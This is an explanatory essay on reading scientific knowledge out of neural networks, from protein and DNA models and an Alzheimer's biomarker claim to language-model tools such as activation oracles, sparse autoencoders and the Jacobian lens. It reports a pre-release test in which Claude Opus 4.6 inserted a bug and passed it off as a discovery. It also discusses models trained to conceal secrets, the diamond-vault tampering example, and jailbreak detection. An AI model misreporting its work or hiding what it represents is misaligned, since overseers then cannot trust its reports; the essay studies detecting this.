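Biologists have far more protein sequences than they have time to label, so a readout of what a model has learned can be useful to them even before it leads to a discovery. In *InterPLM*, a 2024 preprint, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons per layer matched known concepts, and they covered only 15.

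Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA, with up to 40 billion parameters. It learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all the main branches of life. Its developers, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for places where proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on or off, and for the remains of viruses in bacterial genomes.

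For both models, the main evidence is that features agree with labels biologists had already made. The features can therefore suggest labels missing from a database, though a biologist would still have to check each suggestion. Some of InterPLM's features were consistent but matched no existing label. These could reflect unknown biology or a quirk of the model, and comparing them with a database can't show which.

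Goodfire's *Life Sciences* advertises a more medical kind of annotation, predicting whether a human gene variant causes disease. The company claims the best performance so far on 839,000 variants from the public database ClinVar and offers interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the database.

Other researchers say they have found new patterns. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image network that was used to find new features of cell shape that help predict which proteins an immune cell makes. Another network, trained on judges' decisions and police photographs of defendants, was used to show how defendants' faces affect those decisions.

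### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

The best-known claim of a discovery came from Goodfire and Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, in early 2026. Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

Prima Mente's 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, learned to predict DNA sequences together with their methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. It trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a tag. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that cells release into the blood, mostly when they die.

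Prima Mente added a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease by combining Pleiades's representations of many fragments from one person. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains how the researchers then worked out what the classifier relied on.

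The researchers first used probes, which could read a fragment's methylation and length from Pleiades's last layer. The probes recovered much less about where in the genome the fragment came from. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

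The length of DNA fragments in blood reflects how DNA is packed in cells. It is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, with about 147 letters around each core and about 167 including the linking stretch. Enzymes tend to cut between the spools, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. When Goodfire plotted Pleiades's representations by fragment length, they formed a U-shaped curve whose bend changed near these values. The company suggests that the model represents those lengths with extra precision. However, its post describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and a peak in another, so this evidence is hard to assess.

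The researchers next tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven simple statistics about fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They resampled the training data 100 times, kept the 11 candidates selected at least 90 times, and used them in a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a linear probe.

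They tested the formula on 25 people from a different cohort, OPTIMA. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Score on the OPTIMA cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
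| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

In one respect, this is microscope AI working as intended. The knowledge extracted from the network takes the form of 11 numbers that a doctor could calculate and a statistician could criticise without running Pleiades. The test on a separate cohort also goes further than anything in the nuclear physics study.

But the claim that fragment length generalises better than methylation is still tentative. It is based on only 25 people, and the interval for fragment length starts barely above chance and overlaps widely with the other two intervals.

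Goodfire also tried the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, which the company takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected could get a similar score, so the test doesn't rule that out.

### Whether ordinary statistics would have found it

The final classifier uses ordinary statistics. Goodfire ran the same selection procedure on the methylation and cell-type measures, and anyone who had included fragment length among the candidates could have found a similar formula without inspecting Pleiades. The researchers took some of their size ranges from the model, but the main ones match known nucleosome lengths.

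Fragment length was already a known candidate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, trace its study to a 2012 patent that used shorter fragments to tell cancer patients from healthy people. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, measured it in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people with standard sequencing.

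Liu and colleagues describe an earlier exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people but significantly less of it at two typical lengths, around 166 and 500 letters. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* reports a similar comparison, possibly the same one. Goodfire may be right that nobody had explored fragment patterns systematically in Alzheimer's, but the phrase "novel class of biomarkers" in its research post suggests greater novelty than that.

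Goodfire's own description of its contribution is more modest and more convincing. It calls interpretability a tool for "hypothesis triage", meaning a way to decide which of many possible signals to test first. The researchers expected methylation, and the network pointed them elsewhere. That can save a laboratory a lot of time even if a statistician could have got there too. To measure the saving, though, someone would have to give the same data to a good statistician without access to Pleiades, and Goodfire reports no such comparison. Sharkey and colleagues note a wider complaint that interpretability research often leaves out comparisons with methods that don't use it. (One of the review's authors, Tom McGrath, works at Goodfire. He also led the study of human chess concepts in AlphaZero.)

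The evidence from other groups is mixed. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found no significant difference in median fragment length (167 and 165 letters, p = 0.451). Goodfire's formula could still hold, because it depends on fragments from particular regions of the genome, and a change there could leave the overall median the same. But any effect is probably too subtle to show up in a simple average.

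Fragment length is also easy to disturb. According to Liu and colleagues, the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both change the mix of fragment lengths. Eating can change it too. Half an hour after healthy people ate, the share of short fragments in their blood had risen significantly, and two hours later the trend had reversed. If patients and healthy volunteers came to the clinic at different times of day, a classifier might distinguish them by how recently they had eaten.

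Goodfire tried to limit such effects by ranking each measure within a person instead of using its absolute value. This helps if handling shifts every region by the same amount, but helps less if some regions shift more than others. Liu and colleagues add that fragments with less methylation tend to be shorter, so the length signal may partly reflect methylation.

Goodfire acknowledges the main limitation, which is that its tools show what drives the model's predictions but not whether fragment length is predictive because of the disease or because of how the samples were collected. Only experiments and larger groups of patients can settle that. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, written for potential customers, says that laboratory validation is under way and that a publication will follow. No group outside the two companies is known to have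 confirmed the result.

The companies also stand to gain if the Alzheimer's result is well received. Prima Mente wants to bring a test to the clinic, and Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. For now, the result is a promising hypothesis that inspection helped identify, and it is too early to call it a discovery about the disease.

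### Why few scientists can use the approach

Sharkey and colleagues say that most scientists can't yet use microscope AI because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few people in any field have all three. Each kind of expertise mattered in the cases above. For example, a nuclear physicist could recognise the staircase of magic numbers but might not know how to find it in a network's activations, and a machine-learning researcher who found nine features that track fragment length might not think to ask when the patients had last eaten.

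Companies can assemble a team with all these skills, though it is expensive. Goodfire's scientists joined Prima Mente's team just after it had finished training its model and built the analysis there. A university laboratory with one doctoral student on the problem would struggle to do the same.

Kitouni and colleagues describe the difficulty as translating between the parts of a network and the concepts of a science, which takes sustained work from both sides. They also point out that nobody has a good numerical measure of how understandable an extracted result is. Researchers can tell whether a new formula has a smaller error than the old one, but not how much clearer or more obscure it is, so it is hard to know whether the methods are improving.

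Sharkey and colleagues expect access to widen as interpretability spreads through the sciences and software automates more of the process. This automation should help most with the machine-learning work. Someone who knows the field will still have to decide whether a pattern is new and whether a collection tube could have caused it.

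## Reading knowledge out of language models

Unlike a network trained only on atomic nuclei, a language model has learned from human writing about nearly every subject, so in principle chemists, linguists and historians could all learn from inspecting the same model.

That breadth brings a difficulty, because the model has also had to learn about writers. If a medical text from 1840 blames cholera on bad air, a good predictor continues it with the same explanation, even though its training data also contain plenty of text about the bacterium that causes the disease. The model may therefore represent both what causes cholera and what a given author would write about it, and anyone reading its activations has to tell the two apart.

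People can also ask a language model what it knows. Asking takes almost no effort and no training in machine learning, and the model answers in sentences. A network trained on nuclei can't be questioned in English, so there are fewer alternatives to inspecting it. Asking does use the language model as an oracle rather than a microscope, with the risk that its answers influence people. But inspection takes far more work, so it has to provide something that asking doesn't.

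Inspecting a language model might reveal things that it represents but wouldn't output. A pure predictor continues a question with whatever a likely author would write. If asked what causes Alzheimer's disease, it will give the usual published opinion, even if training on thousands of papers has led it to represent a better one. A chatbot is trained further on answers that people approved of, and people tend to approve of what they already believe.

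### The diamond and the camera

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will record if the vault's machinery carries out a proposed sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond is still there at the end.

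Some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video accurately, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering. People who see only the video will approve such a plan, although the information they need is in the predictor's activations.

An obvious remedy is to train a second system, a "reporter", to read those activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. The reporter could do this by translating what the predictor represents, or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. These two methods give the same answers in every case that people can judge, but differ when the camera is misleading, which is when people can't supply reliable labels.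 The Alignment Research Center considered a series of training methods meant to favour translation, and found a way that each could fail.

The problem applies directly to microscope AI, because the predictor in the example only predicts. Keeping a model from acting doesn't make its knowledge readable, and a tool that learns from human answers may learn to repeat human beliefs.

### Training one model to describe another

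Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something close to a reporter for language models. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in English. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the target model on a text and records the activations at one layer. This gives one list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).
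2. The researcher writes a question for the oracle, such as whether the text is positive, and puts a placeholder in front of it for each recorded list.
3. Near the start of the oracle's own computation, a program adds each recorded list to the oracle's activations at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

The addition in the third step follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

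where v is the recorded list, h is the oracle's own list at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. If v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h has length 10, the program adds (6, 8). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and this puts them all on the same scale.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues then trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

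- **Hidden instructions.** The target model has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its behaviour.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** The researchers turned seven existing collections of labelled text into questions, for example about whether a statement is true.
- **Neighbouring text.** The oracle receives activations from up to 20 tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

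The training took ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. More varied training data usually helped. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and test gave their best result with all three kinds of data. Most scores still rose when the researchers kept the number of examples the same but devoted 60% of them to neighbouring text.

### Hidden words and altered models

The main tests used models that researchers had altered to have a secret. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models.

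In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions in its prompt while concealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. It also beat the earlier tools on models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it.

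The last test used six models trained to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the oracle the difference. An AI agent then used the oracle's description to guess what had changed. Its guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average. A score of 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the harmful training, such as finance, while higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model. A specialised method that needed roughly 100 trial runs to tune scored about the same.

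Finding a secret word one time in five is a clear improvement on 4%, but someone who doesn't already know the word shouldn't trust the oracle's answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses incorrectly and answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt. They add that the altered models are simpler than real ones, since each differs from the original in only a few ways. The oracle also doesn't show how it reached an answer, so researchers can't check its reasoning step by step.

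### Inspection against asking

Even when a model was trained to keep a secret, asking it remained competitive with looking inside it. The best method that didn't involve looking inside the model was to have it continue a text that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret, but did worse on the coded instructions.

Asking the model directly worked far better than using an oracle when the model had no reason to hide anything. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with six attributes, such as a favourite food and a country of origin. They wrote 500 short biographies and interviews about each person and trained models on them. They then ran each model on a sentence containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person. Oracles for the three openly available models were right about 14% of the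 time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. When asked directly for the same facts, the openly available models were right more than 80% of the time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oracle. The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may not have stored the facts robustly. Also, a name in a sentence may not make a model retrieve everything it has learned about the person, whereas a question about food prompts it to retrieve the food. In related work, ordinary probes reached only 25%.

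But anyone using a language model as a microscope would face the same difficulty. They can read only what their chosen text brings into the activations. The most reliable text is often the question itself, and a model given the question is about to answer it anyway. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle could detect made-up answers from activations, but that simple prompting also worked well.

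### When the describing model guesses

Unlike a probe, which only returns a score for one property, an activation oracle can write any sentence, including one that describes something that isn't in the activations. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop the method, gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to describe users might combine the clues and report "Irish" as if the model already represented that conclusion. Anthropic warns that, in the worst case, the oracle may invent something plausible.

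This matters more for knowledge about the world than for secret words. Suppose a chemist records a model's activations while it reads about an enzyme, then asks the oracle which metal the enzyme needs. The oracle might recover the enzyme's name from the activations and answer "zinc" from what it learned in training, since it began as a copy of the target and shares its training data. The answer may be correct, but the chemist could have got it by asking either model directly.

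The invented people help to rule this out, because the oracle came from the original model, which had never seen their biographies. The researchers also used a shuffled version of the data, presumably so that the oracle couldn't guess a person's country from the name. The 14% score is therefore better evidence of reading than a higher score on familiar facts would be, though it is also a sign that the reading is still weak.

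For ordinary subjects, a researcher could ask the oracle the same question twice, once with the recorded activations and once with only the text that produced them. If the oracle gives the same answer both times, the text alone is enough to explain it. Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to autoencoder features by comparing a trained network with a random one.

Like the unwanted reporter in the vault example, an oracle could also learn to repeat human mistakes. Its training includes questions about whether statements are true, and it learns to match the human labels. If the labelers share a mistaken belief, training rewards the oracle for agreeing with them. The tests with secrets don't measure this risk, because the researchers planted the secrets and so knew the right answers.

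### A setback for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't write sentences, so they can't add their own conclusions in this way. They can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about, which Anthropic considers an advantage over oracles, at least in principle. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply, and the final test used jailbreaks that were absent from training. That test also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

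The team expected autoencoders to do well here. A detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so should cope better with new ones. The results went the other way:

- An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A detector using one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
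- A detector using about 20 features did well on examples like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder was evidently losing some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues couldn't say why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe was combining many others, or the model may have such a concept that the autoencoder failed to learn.

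The autoencoder's features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well. In a post about that work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished once they found a strong method to compare with.

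Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because they judged that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still expected autoencoders to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour.

The result is bad news for microscope AI, even though catching harmful requests is a different task from making discoveries. Probes need labelled examples, so they can't replace autoencoders in a search for concepts that people lack. If an autoencoder does badly with an important concept that a linear probe finds easily, it may well do badly with unfamiliar concepts too, and nobody would notice what it had missed.

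### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a cheaper way to turn activations into words, which they applied mainly to Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how a small change to the activations at each layer affects what the model outputs, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a list of activations h, they compute

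scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

J translates h into the form that activations take in the last layer, and norm adjusts their scale. W, the model's own table, converts final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations make the model more likely to output, averaged over many contexts. The method, called the Jacobian lens, needs no labels and no second language model that could add information that isn't in the activations.

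For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the one matching the new concept 70% of the time.

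The readable part of the activations is small. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. This doesn't mean that people can read at most 10% of the model's knowledge or computation.

The readable part of a model's representation has a large effect on its answers for its size. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each possible item into a readable part, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the readable parts of two items put the swapped-in item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%.

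To see what the model could do without this part, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on problems like the spider question fell almost to zero. The model also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, but remained almost as good at classifying the mood of a text and finding an answer in a passage. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the model doesn't need the readable part to recall simple facts, but the evidence is mixed. Scores on a broad multiple-choice exam fell little, while scores on trivia questions that require the model to produce the answer fell below those of a smaller Claude model.

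(The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares a small amount of information among many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss that comparison. Microscope AI needs only the practical claim that some of the activations are readable.)

### Know-how without words

Much of what a model can do doesn't depend on the readable part. In one experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same length and broke its own lines in roughly the right place. No numbers appeared in the readout, and changing the directions for numbers had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The model used the length in both cases, but the length was readable only when the task required the model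 to report it or reason about it.

The Jacobian lens is less useful for microscope AI because it works best on information that the model could put into words, which people can most easily get by asking. A type designer's feel for letters, or a chess player's sense that a position is dangerous, is harder to put into words, like the line lengths. If a language model has picked up patterns in biology that no biologist has described, they may well be in the large part of the activations that the lens can't read.

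The lens is also limited to concepts whose names fit in a single token. "Prompt injection" (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words, and a concept that nobody has named might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones.

The lens has a clearer advantage when a model isn't candid. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens's readout before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In this small case, the model represented one thing and reported another, and catching such cases is useful for auditing a model before release.

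The lens is still some way from solving the vault problem, because it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. "Stolen", "diamond" and "camera" might mean that the diamond is gone, or that the model is representing a failed theft. An activation oracle could output an answer, but that answer might be a guess.

### Knowledge about the model or about the world

Almost everything researchers have found with these tools is about models. Karvonen and colleagues recovered secrets and biographies that researchers had put in the models. The DeepMind team learned which tool detects harmful requests best. Gurnee and colleagues learned how Claude handles intermediate steps in its reasoning. None of this taught people anything new about spiders, medicine or finance.

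A few results come closer. The Jacobian lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised what a protein does from its raw sequence, which is knowledge about biology. But the researchers could tell that the readout was right, so somebody must already have known the protein's function. Smith and colleagues mention using autoencoders to generate hypotheses about collections of labelled text. This can teach people about the texts, as in the earlier headline example, and is probably the best prospect so far.

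Discoveries are scarce partly because most of this work aims to make models safer. Researchers often test their tools on planted secrets because they can check the answers, but success rates on those secrets don't measure how often a tool would be right about something nobody knows.

A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers would extract claims from its activations, ask the model the same questions directly, and check both sets of answers against later experiments. Inspection would be worth the effort if it produced correct claims that the model didn't give when asked.

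## Whether the tools lose value as systems become more general

The most complete readouts so far came from small or narrow networks, such as the one that adds by rotation, while results for language models have been patchier. This pattern is worrying for microscope AI, which would be most useful for inspecting systems that know more than people do. If the tools get worse as networks become larger and more general, the proposal will fail for those systems.

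### Olah's curve

Olah expected the readability of models to follow a more complicated pattern than a steady decline as they become more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph he liked to draw of this pattern, which is based on conjecture rather than measurements.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, such as the one that predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades, each number has a plain meaning. The curve then falls. Olah thought this was because moderately capable networks can't express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. More capable networks can express the proper concepts, and the curve rises again. He gave the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that was easier to understand than AlexNet, an older and weaker one.

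Olah expected networks to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached about human-level ability. Beyond that point, he thought their concepts would stay crisp but become alien and hard for people to follow.

Hubinger doubted the final drop in readability. He thought it was an artefact of having a human reader, and that for an "amplified overseer", roughly a person helped by AI, readability might keep rising or at least level off. On this view, readability depends on the reader as well as the network, so measurements made with one year's tools may not hold the next year.

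### Better design or greater size

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the rising part of the curve, where models should become easier to interpret as they improve, and found that larger vision models were no easier to interpret. This counts against Olah's prediction, since his own example came from image classifiers.

Newer evidence comes from Nick Cammarata, whom Olah credited with the term "microscope AI". Cammarata studied neurons at OpenAI, became pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and now works at Goodfire. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that much of the famous evidence that networks are unreadable was misread.

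A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated things. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they might have in common. He concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These extra cases matter because someone looking for a link between two groups of pictures can probably invent one.

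Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements that other designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for particular cars. If this holds up, Olah was right that image networks can become clearer but wrong about why, because networks with little capacity learn coarse concepts rather than confused ones. The result is also compatible with Zimmermann and colleagues' findings, since Cammarata's gain came from better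 design, not greater size.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Language models had looked much harder to interpret than image models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models, and teams that mapped the same model got different results.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used AI to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. By the project's loosest measure, about 1.7% were interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

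The essay also covers Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction matters because many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

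Here g is the gate, u is the other number, and a is the neuron's activation. When g is 3, the gate is open and SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so a u of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and a u of −2 gives −5.7. When g is −3, the gate is almost shut, and the same two values of u give only −0.28 and 0.28. The neuron multiplies a by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text, so positive and negative activations change that representation in opposite directions. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) note that the four combinations of signs of g and u sometimes have quite different functions.

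The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is good work that some readers have overhyped, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

The two GPT-2 XL figures are the most comparable, since they describe the same network. That network didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or an easier standard. The standard did change, because the earlier figure counts neurons that an automatic description fitted well, while Cammarata's counts neurons with one main meaning. With 500 neurons, the margin of error from sampling is only about four percentage points, but deciding what counts as one meaning could easily move the result by more than that.

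Only the step from 70% to 90% could reflect a larger or more modern model, and the unit being counted also changes there. For example, a gated neuron might respond to volcanoes when it is positive and to recipes when it is negative. It would count as one mixed neuron but as two clean poles. Many older studies would have missed the second pole because, as *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* observes, they concentrated on large positive activations.

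Cammarata acknowledges much of this in a note to the essay, explaining that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages or to steam engines. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He included a single score because early reviewers wanted one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

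The figures are therefore weak evidence that larger language models are easier to interpret. They are better evidence that researchers in 2023 underestimated how much there was to interpret, so the dip in Olah's curve seems partly due to flaws in the interpretability tools.

### What the critics doubt

Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small network adds and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

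He also worries that explanations may be incomplete. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. Nanda had doubts about complete explanations well before the essay came out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by his team, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems directly.

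Other critics were harsher. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article in which Chris Potts of Stanford University dismisses the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His estimate doesn't strictly contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what they do together.

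### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper Cammarata had promised, appeared on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them.

To test how many neurons matter at any moment, the researchers switched off, at each step, the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which parts of the network make each neuron fire and which parts use its output, and sorted these patterns into "modes", or roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with by far the largest effect.

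Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them in words, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. When the researchers replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
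- **Writing new text.** The descriptions were good enough to produce passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much more convincing than a list of well-chosen examples, because a wrong description would usually fail them. Detection against random text is the easiest of the three, since an unrelated passage rarely mentions the neuron's subject. A description could pass and still miss a neuron's rare second role, such as the tornado mode the paper reports in a neuron for Colorado.

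Tigges and colleagues also claim less than the essay's title suggests. They write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and that a typical neuron has a small set of functions, not always a single meaning. Their main results come from one model, so they can't settle whether readability improves with model size.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found one neuron in a small Llama model that fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though someone who looked only at what activates it would see a strange mixture. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

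### What remains of superposition

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit in which a feature appears to spread this way.

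He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new triggers from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list of triggers looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen how it developed.

A neuron can also respond to several things for reasons unrelated to either theory. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a network stores its concepts in separate directions that don't line up with single neurons. Suppose two neurons hold two concepts, one as the direction (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons, and reading along the two directions separates the concepts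 perfectly.

Clean neurons also wouldn't rule out superposition in the rest of a language model. The neurons write to a shared list of numbers with far fewer entries than there are neurons, so they can't each have a separate direction in it. Cammarata's contribution to microscope AI is more practical, because if neurons are mostly readable, researchers can study them directly without training a sparse autoencoder that loses some of the information.

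### Concepts that people don't share

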